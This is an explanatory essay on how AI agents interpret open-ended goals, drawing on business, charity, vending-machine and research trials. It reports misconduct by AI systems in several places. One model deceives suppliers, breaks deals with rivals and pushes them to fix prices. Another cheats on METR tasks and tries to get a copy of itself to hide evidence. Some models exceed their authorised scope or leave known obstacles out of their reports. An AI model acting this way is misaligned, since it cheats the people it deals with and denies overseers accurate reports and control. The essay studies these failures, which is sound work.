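| ARC-AGI-3 | The rules and the goal | By acting | The designers' winning state |
| GDPval with short prompts | Context, method and format | From the files, or not at all | An expert's comparison with a professional's work |
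| QuestBench | One fact | By choosing one question | The question that makes the problem solvable |
| Shortened bug reports | Details of the fault | From the code or the user | A repair that passes the tests |
| UserBench | The user's preferences | By conversation and search | The preferences written beforehand |

GDPval comes closest to allowing several answers, because an expert may prefer work that looks nothing like the original. But even the short prompt specifies what to produce. Nobody in these experiments has to decide whether a legal brief was the right document to write, or whether to fix a particular bug before the others.

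Suppose the manager of a small theatre asks for larger weekday audiences. The last bus leaves twenty minutes before the usual final curtain, tickets cost twice as much as at the cinema, and most regulars have already seen this season's plays. In a game like those of ARC-AGI-3, only one of the three fixes would end the level. In an experiment with a simulated user, the manager would know that the bus was the problem and would say so when asked. In the theatre, all three problems are real, the budget covers one remedy, and the manager doesn't know which is best. An earlier start would suit people without cars, cheaper tickets would bring in students, and new plays might attract both groups but lose some regulars.

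A system could score 100% in every experiment in the table without ever facing a choice like this. It would have shown that it can find a fact, ask for one and recognise success. We still would not know whether it would think of all three problems or settle on cheaper tickets because that is what theatres usually try.

An experimenter could control part of this choice without declaring one answer correct. She could plant the three causes in the theatre's records and count how many a system finds before it recommends anything. She could then give two copies of the system the same records, except that in one set the manager founded the theatre for villagers who couldn't get to the city. The bus should matter more in that version. If both copies gave the same recommendation for the same reasons, the system would probably have been solving the problem of empty seats in general, and its recommendation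 would fit this manager's goal only by coincidence.

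## What happens when systems are given open goals in real settings

Since 2025, companies and researchers have given agents goals much like the theatre manager's, with real money, customers or research questions, and without deciding the right answer beforehand. The agents have gone wrong in three ways. In the theatre example, an agent could choose a poor problem, by repainting the foyer when people stay away because they would miss the last bus home. It could choose a good problem but solve it badly, by moving the performance to seven o'clock but leaving half past seven on the tickets. It could also fail to notice that its result misses the goal. If it filled the stalls by giving away tickets and reported success, the audience would be larger, but the manager still couldn't pay the heating bill. Bad execution is only weak evidence that a system can't interpret goals, but choosing a poor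 problem or failing to notice a missed goal is more direct evidence.

### Starting a business from one request

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship and writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its public launch. He told it to "launch a business to make me money". He wanted at least $20,000 in a year, offered no more than 20 minutes of his time a month, and left everything else to the model. Suleyman's money-making test also sets a target sum without specifying the kind of business.

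Fable screened 22 ideas and chose Prebid Brief, a service that would tell equipment sales reps which park and water projects local governments were funding or designing, before those projects went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. It also compiled files on the equipment that cities already own, its age and what they paid for it, and drew up prices and a marketing plan. It estimated its chance of success at 20% to 40%.

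The model then began to schedule the tasks for running the business and asked to start sending public-records requests to local governments. Mollick told it to make a demonstration instead. He worried that it would take customers' money and give them something poor in return. The plan also assumed infrastructure that didn't exist yet, and he didn't know how well the model would handle sales and marketing.

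Mollick, the only judge, wrote that the plan would have impressed him if a team of his MBA students had produced it at the end of a semester. His opinion is good evidence that the system chose its problem well, because he evaluates business plans all the time. The idea also suits the request because a language model can read hundreds of council agendas that no sales rep has time for, and the work needs little from Mollick. The system also sensibly asked him before writing to governments on his behalf.

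But nobody bought anything, so the trial doesn't show whether the business would have worked. One unfinished attempt also can't show whether the model's estimate was realistic. Testing the estimate would take many launches, of which roughly 20% to 40% should reach the target if it is right. Mollick suspects he could make a real attempt at the business if a person put in a few hours a week, far more than the 20 minutes a month he had offered.

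Other agents have made sales. Andon Labs, a company that puts agents in charge of businesses, runs *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test in which models devise their own business ideas and compete to make the most profit in the real world. Eight of the listed ventures had made a total of 11 sales and lost $1,142. One of them, Same Day Funeral Programs, had made two sales and lost $503. Two sales are too few to tell why it did badly. A family with three days to arrange a funeral may well need printing in a hurry, so the agent may have chosen a reasonable problem and then failed to reach customers. Or perhaps most families get their programmes from the funeral director, so there was never much of a market.

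### Running a real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a longer trial with a narrower goal. Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude, named Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions for the vending machine, which were to "generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products" from wholesalers. The instructions specified the kind of business, but Claudius had to choose the products, suppliers and prices. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers through Slack, the office chat system.

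The first version ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 for about a month and lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. For the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, it used Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic also gave Claudius a browser, customer records, a display of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. New instructions made Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a loss became rare, partly because the agent had become better at the job and partly because customers had begun to tire of pressing it for discounts.

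Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to turn the general aim of making money into specific targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss. Discounts fell by about 80%. But Cash tripled refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it. Cutting discounts was a reasonable aim, but Cash failed to detect that its other decisions were defeating the purpose. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started to make money despite Cash's decisions.

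Claudius also chose good problems but proposed solutions that it had no right to carry out. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's legal minimum. Another employee proposed a contract fixing the price of a large quantity of onions for January. Both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

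People did a good deal of the work. Claudius had to check with a human before every purchase, and people delivered the goods and filled the shelves. Andon Labs ran seven machines like this in various offices, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that it charged the agents a fee for help with ordering and restocking. Anthropic concluded that the agents still needed a great deal of human support, some of it to get them out of trouble with customers. That conclusion is more credible because Anthropic has an interest in showing that its models improve.

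In April 2026, Andon Labs gave an agent named Luna much more freedom. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and let Luna "do whatever it wanted with it", as quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*. Luna's goal was to make the shop profitable, according to NDTV's *Meet Luna, An AI Bot Running Boutique Store With 2 Human Employees*, and it had $100,000 and a credit card. Luna chose to open a boutique selling candles, books and art prints that it had designed itself. It found painters online, instructed them by telephone, and interviewed and chose two staff. Fortune (2026) reports that they are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay.

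The shop has lost money from the start. The rent is $7,500 a month, and Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day in revenue to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, relaying a Bloomberg report. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts revenue at about $20,000 after some five months, or roughly $130 a day. A little over $60,000 of the budget was left.

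The real loss is probably larger than this suggests. If the shop took in $20,000 and its budget still fell by $40,000, it spent about $60,000 from that budget. Five months' rent would be $37,500, and etailment reports another $20,000 or so in fees to Anthropic for the model. That would leave only about $2,500 for five months of wages, stock, painting and shelves, so Andon Labs must be paying some of these costs separately.

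Many of Luna's mistakes were in execution. It ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and then listed them for sale. It failed to schedule any staff, so the shop stayed closed for three days. It priced a history of the atomic bomb, normally $25, at $48. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance policy it had written. Andon Labs also had to step in several times over employment law.

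But opening a boutique at all may have been the more serious mistake. The rent alone would be nearly twice the revenue, and better prices might not have closed that gap. Nobody ran a different kind of shop nearby for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from choosing a boutique and how much came from mistakes such as the toilet-seat covers.

Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, suggests that the shop has no clear purpose except as marketing for Andon Labs. If so, it may be serving its owner quite well even while it loses money. The company would also have less reason to publicise an uneventful shop that made a small profit, so the anecdotes reported in newspapers may not be typical of what Luna does each day.

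One purchase at a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm shows a failure of interpretation more clearly than the café's accounts do. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes the company's report that Mona, the agent in charge, noticed that fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly and ordered 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The café wanted tomatoes that lasted longer so that it could sell fresh sandwiches, and tinned tomatoes don't suit those. The baristas saw the mistake, and eventually put Mona's odder purchases on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

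### Running a simulated shop

Andon Labs also tests models on simulated vending machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, in which a model runs one machine for a simulated year. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The model's score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Every run starts from the same conditions, so the test compares models more fairly than one shop in San Francisco does, but the model doesn't have to decide what business to be in.

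Claude Opus 5 set a record average of $11,182 in July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The article attributes the figure to a version of the vending test in which several models compete. The average is about 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn in a year. The comparison is rough because the $63,000 is an estimate, not a person's actual result, and because competition may change how much a model can earn.

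In the competitive version, the goal is to make more money than the other models. TechFeed reports that Opus 5 started wholesaling without anyone suggesting it, and offered its rivals bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. The model had found a new and potentially lucrative problem to work on, which is part of interpreting a general goal. It also broke agreements with its rivals 11 times, compared with twice for GPT-5.6 Sol and once for Kimi K3. It invented competing offers when negotiating with suppliers, and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds.

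Most shop owners would not accept this as a reasonable reading of "make money". Few want a manager who cheats their customers, and getting competitors to follow one's prices is illegal in many countries. But the benchmark measures only the balance, so it rewards this reading. Lukas Petersson, a founder of Andon Labs, has said that more ruthless models made more profit in its tests, so a high score can be a sign of worse interpretation.

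A model may recognise the simulation and treat it as a game, as a considerate person might bankrupt her friends at Monopoly. TechFeed quotes Petersson's reply that nobody has shown that models can tell a simulation from a real business as reliably as people can.

### Raising money for charity

In the AI Village, agents with their own computers pursue open goals on the internet while the public watches. AI Digest, which organises it, has twice told the agents to "collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it" (AI Digest, *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, 2026). The 2026 message also recommended a widely known charity and asked the agents to see how far they could get compared with the year before.

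In 2025, four AI agents raised $1,984 for Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium. AI Digest reports that they had trouble with email forms and file sharing, and tended to write documents about coordinating instead of raising money. In 2026, newer agents built a 29-page campaign site, videos, a trivia game and a memory game for Médecins Sans Frontières, and raised $510 from 17 donors.

Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, rejects the conclusion that the older models were better fundraisers, because the comparison was not controlled. In 2025, the agents shared their chat room with people, who helped them and gave most of the money. In 2026, the chat was for agents only, fewer people were following, and a fundraiser run by AI was no longer a novelty.

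Even so, the agents of 2026 chose a poor problem to work on, aiming most of their promotion at other AI systems, which rarely have money to give. Claude Opus joined ClawPrint, a small blogging site for agents, and wrote 187,270 of the site's 187,460 comments. The agents seem to have turned "raise money" into "get attention" and looked for attention where posting was easiest. They moved towards human audiences after criticism.

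The agents also misjudged their progress. They had found a figure of $232 on one agent's fundraising page, took it for the previous year's total, and celebrated when they passed it. Twelve days after the start, an organiser told them the real total was about $2,000. They changed their target at once, but checking a second page would have shown them earlier that they were far behind. A member of the public also pointed out that their thank-you letters were misleading, because the letters were neither personal nor from the agents. Most of these details come from a language model's summary, and AI Digest warns that the summary may contain mistakes.

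### Answering a research question

Research is a useful comparison with business because experts can judge an answer without waiting for customers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was built for. The agents had to answer the question in a paper good enough for a top conference, and the original papers' authors graded the results.

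The main trials used Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw harness. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, its own computer and access to the open web. People stepped in three times, to repair a fault in the harness, to extend the deadline by 24 hours and to ask for a more readable draft. The agents were not competing on equal terms, because the original authors had worked for months. However, Kirgis and colleagues set the budgets with the original authors' advice, and neither agent spent even half of its $3,000.

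The agents did all the engineering without help. They fixed faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The agents' first ideas were also good, and resembled the approaches the original authors had tried first.

But they gave up on these ideas too quickly. One agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on one after five. The other considered six approaches to the detection problem and rejected them all within fourteen hours, based on small or artificial tests. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

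This second agent had in effect replaced its problem with an easier one. People often restate a problem partway through, but they should do so because they have learned something about the goal. This agent switched after learning only that six quick attempts had failed. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their design may have encouraged the switch, because the agent had to produce a paper and could not report that it had no answer.

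Both papers were clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The graders knew an AI had written them and might have preferred their own methods. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They disclose this, and published the reviews and most of the logs so others can check. When they repeated the detection task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, most of the failures recurred, though this agent found a real data set that suited the question. The result is fairly convincing for these models on these two questions, but two is a very small sample.

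### Choosing the research question

The agents in that experiment received a question from people who already knew it was worth asking. Mollick had Fable 5.2 choose the question as well. He asked it to find an unsolved empirical problem in entrepreneurship research, find the data, register its hypothesis and methods in advance, write the paper and have other agents criticise it.

Fable chose to study whether cheaper registration leads to more real businesses. It found that registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its fee for registering a company from $50 to $1. They fell by about 17% when the United Kingdom raised its fee from £12 to £50. Later records of business activity showed no comparable changes, which suggests that many of the extra companies never did much. In One Useful Thing, Mollick calls the topic important and the design clever. On a first reading, he thought the paper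 was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students.

So the model seems to have chosen a good problem, but it carried out the rest less well. Researchers register a study publicly before they see the results so that they can't adjust the hypothesis afterwards. Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after earlier results had come in, which defeats the purpose. The paper also grew to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick considers it unpublishable in this form. Nobody, including him, has fully checked the results, so even his favourable judgement is provisional.

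In the companies that build these models, people still choose most of the problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or release a system.

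OpenAI also sorted the text that its coding agents produced for researchers by kind of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Very little of the text was high-level planning. This probably understates how much the agents contribute to planning, because a one-sentence decision can lead to a 10,000-line program. But OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The company has a strong incentive to present its agents as independent, so what it reports about how much people still direct them is fairly credible.

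Like the developers who supervise coding agents, OpenAI's researchers may keep making these decisions themselves for reasons unrelated to the agents' abilities. The announcement therefore doesn't show whether the agents would choose good problems.

### Noticing that a result misses the goal

A person who chooses the wrong problem can recover if she notices that the result isn't what anyone wanted. Another of Mollick's trials tested this ability almost by accident. In 1941, the poet W. H. Auden taught a notoriously hard literature course at the University of Michigan that assigned 6,000 pages of reading. Mollick asked the model to recreate the course in a fun and engaging way that would teach people about poetry without being punishing.

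Fable researched the course, wrote a piece on each of its 35 major works, and had other agents check the claims against the sources. Its first version was a fifteen-week course website with tests, which Mollick found accurate but joyless. When he asked for something beautiful, it produced a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem in minutes but had not identified any of them itself.

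Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste, his own instructions or some other weakness. The bells may be partly his fault, since "beautiful" leaves a lot open. The tests are harder to excuse, because he had asked for fun and no punishment, which was enough for the model to see that fifteen weeks of tests was the wrong result. Its checkers had looked for factual errors, but a course without them can still be dull.

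The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment failed differently, because they did receive warnings. A separate reviewing agent read their drafts as a conference referee would, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, but neither went back to look for a better approach. Because both papers were bad, the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewer could recognise a good one or would have rejected any paper.

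Giving a system a critic therefore isn't enough. Fable answered its critics with more analyses and Opus 4.8 answered its reviewer with more caveats, and both papers became harder to read. A good researcher who got the same comments would eventually have asked whether she was writing the right paper.

### Comparing agents with people

Most of these trials have no human comparison, so it is hard to say how bad the failures are.

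| Trial | Setting | What people did | Who or what judged it | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prebid Brief | Real sources, but no trading | Stopped it before launch | Mollick | His experience of student plans |
| Project Vend | Real shop | Approved purchases, filled shelves, corrected mistakes | Anthropic, partly from profits | None |
| Andon Market | Real shop | Signed the lease, employed the staff, enforced employment law | Andon Labs and reporters, partly from the accounts | None |
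| Vending-Bench 2 | Simulation | Nothing during the year | The final balance | An estimate of what a strong strategy would earn |
| AI Village, 2026 | Real donors | Corrected the target, criticised the campaign | Money raised | None |
| Two NeurIPS questions | Real research | Supplied the questions, fixed a fault, extended the deadline | The original authors | Papers that took months |
| Company fees paper | Real data | Less than an hour of Mollick's time | Mollick and another model | His experience of PhD students |

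Without a group of people given the same task, observers tend to compare Luna with an imagined competent manager who never orders too much stock. Suppose twenty people each received $100,000 and a lease at $7,500 a month. If fifteen of them were also losing money after five months, Luna's losses would look ordinary, and the toilet-seat covers would look like a typical new shopkeeper's mistake. If eighteen were making a profit, the losses would be a serious mark against the agent.

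Selective publication can also make the systems look more or less capable than they are. Mollick reported the trials he found instructive, Anthropic and OpenAI were describing their own products, and Andon Labs benefits from attention whether its agents succeed or fail. Almost every result comes from one or two attempts, and another attempt with the same model might have led to a different choice of business or charity.

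The reports also tested different models. Project Vend's second phase used models from 2025, and the research experiment left out Anthropic's strongest model because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in AI research. Fable 5.2 is the newest model in these reports and made the best choices of problem. But it also had the shortest test, because Mollick stopped its business before the first sale.

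A better trial would judge the choice of problem separately from the outcome. Experimenters could give ten AI agents and ten people the same goal, budget and information, and ask each to write down which problem they meant to solve and why before spending anything. Judges who didn't know which proposals came from people could then rate the choices, so a shop that later failed because its street flooded would not count against the decision to open it. A few months later, the experimenters could use the accounts to assess how well each participant had carried out their plan.

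## Which obstacles explain the failures

Even a trial that tested choosing a problem separately from solving it wouldn't show why an agent chose badly. Researchers and critics have proposed several causes, and each would need a different remedy.

Suppose a clinic manager asks an agent to do something about waiting times. Patients wait 50 minutes on average, mostly because the clinic books blood tests from 9:00, but the nurse who does them takes her son to school and can't start until 9:30. The agent may have had no practice in finding such causes, or have no information about the nurse. It may try to lower the 50-minute figure without helping patients, treat the task as finished when it isn't, or move appointments without permission.

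### Practice on problems with checkable answers

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a stated problem several times, a program checks each answer, and training makes outputs like those that passed more likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a timetabling problem and two pass. In a simple version of the method, a pass scores 1 and a failure 0, and the trainers subtract the average score, 0.25, from each. Training then reinforces the two successes with weight +0.75 each and discourages the six failures with weight −0.25 each.

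This requires someone to write the problem and the check beforehand. All eight attempts are at the same problem, so the differences between their rewards don't show whether the problem was worth solving. A model could practise on a million timetables without ever having to decide whether a clinic's timetable is what needs fixing.

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, suggests in its *Research Update* (2025) that models trained this way may do better on work that a program can check than on other work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested fit this pattern, since they did all the engineering themselves but abandoned promising research ideas within hours.

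However, a long task with a check at the end gives some practice in choosing. An agent that has to repair a website must decide whether the fault is in the database or the payment page, and it earns the reward only if it looks in the right place. Models may also learn about choosing from their training text, which includes much writing about good and bad decisions. Mollick's trials, in which Fable 5.2 chose a plausible business and a good research topic, suggest that models learn something about choosing from one source or the other. They probably lack practice in choosing the overall problem to work on.

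To provide that practice, trainers would have to reward good choices that no program can check. METR raises the possibility of using language models as judges. Given the clinic's records, a judge could score "the nurse starts at half past nine" above "buy more chairs". But if the judge also missed the nurse's start time, it would reward whichever explanation sounded most convincing, and the model being trained would learn to write convincing explanations.

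### Roitblat's claim that people do the hard part

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) argues more broadly that current models succeed because people have already solved most of each problem for them, a dependence he calls "anthropogenic debt". He lists seventeen human contributions, including the training data, the number of layers in the network, the selection of problems and the prompt, and only one by the machine, adjusting the parameters. He compares crediting the model with the result to crediting someone with running a marathon after they drove to within a few feet of the finish.

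One of Roitblat's examples is a study in which Goh and colleagues compared how well doctors and a language model made diagnoses. The researchers had spent considerable time developing the prompt for the model working alone, while doctors who used the same model wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat attributes the difference in results to the people who wrote the better prompt.

Roitblat also thinks that some problems need an insight that no step-by-step procedure will produce. One example is a checkerboard of 32 red and 32 black squares with two opposite corners, both red, cut off. The problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Someone could try millions of arrangements, or notice that every domino covers one red and one black square, so the dominoes can't cover 30 red squares and 32 black ones. Roitblat accepts that a model can repeat this solution,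 because people have published it, but expects models to fail when nobody has published the insight.

Much of his list concerns how a model was made. A doctor gets credit for her diagnoses even though she didn't design her own brain or choose what her primary school taught. For goal interpretation, the contributions that matter are the ones people make for each job, such as selecting the problem, writing the prompt and deciding what counts as a good answer.

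Some results since 2025 count against Roitblat even there. In ARC-AGI-3, nobody told GPT-6 Astra what winning meant, and it devised its own shorthand for each game. Roitblat says that a generally intelligent model must create its own representations, and the shorthand is a modest example. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, which is hard to explain as repetition of published solutions.

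Roitblat would reply that we can't tell the method from success, just as we can't tell who took the cookies from an empty jar. This is true of any single score, but an examiner can often distinguish two methods by changing the problem. If the examiner removes one red and one black square from the board instead, dominoes can always cover the rest, so a solver that has only memorised the famous answer will get this version wrong.

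Other results support him. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), every assignment in one of the legal benchmarks that OpenAI used to test its November model, GPT-6.2 Astra, comes with a detailed brief. Another benchmark leaves the model to decide which figures to take from spreadsheets and reports, for example to calculate what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI says Astra answered 62.5% of those questions correctly on all five attempts, which would require about 91% accuracy on each attempt if every question were equally hard. Finding the figures is part of formulating a problem, but somebody else had already decided to calculate transport spending.

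OpenAI also tells developers to keep supplying structure. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advises them to spell out the outcome and the decisions that need the user's input when the model will work unattended. Roitblat therefore seems right about how people normally use these systems, but too pessimistic about what the systems can do without such help. Researchers could measure how much of this structure models still need by giving each new model the same jobs with shorter and shorter briefs, as OpenAI did on a small scale with GPT-5.

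### Scores that stand in for goals

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal. The clinic's proxy might be the time between a patient's arrival at the desk and the start of the appointment. An agent could halve it by asking patients to wait in their cars until they get a text message to come in. Training on scores encourages this kind of solution whenever raising the score is easier than achieving the goal.

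In June 2026, METR (2026) found it almost impossible to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and METR estimates it from software tasks rated by how long they take skilled people. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Sol's estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts.

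| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with that harness. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's account before publication, but METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

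Cheating doesn't always show that a model has misunderstood the goal. Some of the strategies broke the task's rules. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had concealed misbehaviour, including some in which it tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. Concealment makes sense only if someone would object, so in those cases the model probably understood what people wanted and acted against it. In other cases, the instructions may have been unclear. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so better wording might prevent some of it.

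A proxy can also be misleading when nobody cheats. In a 2025 study, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real issues from two open-source software projects and hid the tests that the projects' developers had written. The model's code passed those tests in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of its solutions by hand and found that none could be used as is, including the four that had passed. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had missing or substandard documentation. METR roughly estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each of the four, about a third of the average time a developer had taken to do a whole task in the study.

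A larger study followed in March 2026. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project's code, to review 296 changes written by five models and 47 human changes that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them which changes came from a machine. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human changes, so METR treated 68% as full marks, and a model with an approval rate of 34% would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the machine-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

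This doesn't prove that the inability will last. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the models' mistakes had already become less serious. Claude 4 Opus failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more often produced code that worked but was badly written. Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved how well the code was written. The models also had one attempt each, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the remaining faults.

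OpenAI points out that tests can also reject a solution that works as well as the original, because developers often write tests to confirm one particular change. METR looked for such cases in a small sample and found them in only one of 27 issues.

Better measures would reduce the problem, and a maintainer's review is clearly better than a set of tests. But someone still has to decide what a measure should include. If the clinic also counted the time patients spend in the car park, the agent might shorten every appointment to four minutes. A more lasting remedy would be an agent that treats the figure as evidence of how patients' mornings go, and tells the manager when the figure improves but their mornings don't.

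### Local knowledge and what an agent retains

A model's training normally ends before its job begins, and its parameters stay fixed while it works. Anything it learns about the clinic has to be in the text it can currently read or in notes it can look up. If the nurse explains in March why she can't start at nine, a human receptionist would probably still remember in June, but the agent may book blood tests for nine again if nobody kept the message.

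Losing information hurts performance. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when the harness preserved its earlier reasoning and summarised long histories. What a model retains can also depend on technical details hidden from the user. Search Engine Journal reports that, starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI's programming interface drops saved reasoning if an application edits the earlier conversation, switches to an older model or changes the user's account. An application that tidies up old messages could therefore remove the agent's record of why it made a decision.

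But METR's 2025 study suggests that missing information is only part of the difficulty. The two projects documented their conventions well and held their discussions in public, and METR checked that none of the tasks needed private knowledge. The agent could have looked up what documentation the projects expected, but still left much of it out. To use local knowledge, an agent has to look for it and recognise that it matters. METR used a basic harness and thinks instructions with good examples from each project might have helped.

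METR's agents didn't receive reviews and try again, so the results don't show whether an agent would remember to include documentation after ten rejections. Searchable notes could help with facts that someone thinks to write down, but they would help less with what a receptionist learns without noticing, such as how to tell when a patient who says she is fine needs to see someone now. Developers could let a model's parameters change as it works, but the model might then learn the clinic's bad habits as well as its good ones, or carry one patient's details into another clinic.

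### Judging one's own results

In training with verifiable rewards, a program checks the model's answers, but no program will check whether the agent has done enough to reduce waiting times, so it has to judge for itself. It may stop after reprinting the appointment cards, or keep redesigning the waiting room after the queue has gone. Mollick saw a related weakness when Fable 5.2 produced an accurate but joyless poetry course and didn't identify the fault until he complained.

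Developers have made progress in keeping agents from stopping too soon, a problem OpenAI calls "model laziness". According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra, an update OpenAI had planned for October 2026, was better at avoiding it. But an agent can finish every step and still give a misleading account of the result. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that its two November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

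In such a report, the clinic's agent might state that waiting times have fallen to 20 minutes and leave out that it couldn't open the records for Thursday, the busiest day. Because the agent knew about the obstacle, this is a failure to report rather than to notice, but it still prevents the manager from correcting the mistake.

Honest reporting may be easier to train than judging whether a result serves a vague goal. Trainers can plant an obstacle, such as a locked file, and check whether the agent's report mentions it. The agent's judgment is harder to check because trainers may themselves disagree about whether the result serves the goal.

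OpenAI's guide for GPT-6.2 gives users more opportunities to catch mistakes. Its suggested prompts tell the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions, state them and keep working. The model should stop and ask if the scope changes substantially, it can't proceed, or the user has to make a decision. Developers can also add a tool that lets the model ask a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer, so asking delays less of the work. But the model still has to recognise when one of the conditions for asking applies.

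### Acting without permission

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users about its work.

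The permitted actions are part of a concrete problem, so an agent that ignores them is solving a different problem from the one its user set. Jain also described a difficult trade-off for OpenAI, according to Digital Trends, between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles.

One reason for the failures is that limits and obstacles can look the same. Suppose a clinic's booking system blocks an agent from moving a consultant's appointments. A good agent looks for another way to make the change if the cause is a software fault, but stops and asks if the clinic has reserved that decision for the consultant. The error message may be the same either way, and an agent that was mostly rewarded for finishing tasks may treat every block as a fault.

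The tendency doesn't simply increase as models become more capable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an older and weaker model, but that GPT-6.1 then did worse. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier update. OpenAI says the new model performs about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend. These results come from OpenAI's tests of its own products. OpenAI also found that the new model shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring.

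The reports about GPT-6.1 don't establish whether it misread its limits or understood them and carried on. Clearer instructions would help in the first case, but the second would require different training. The clinic could also block the agent's access to the consultant's diary, which would protect the consultant but wouldn't make the agent better at interpreting what the manager wants.

### Closing gaps or a missing ability

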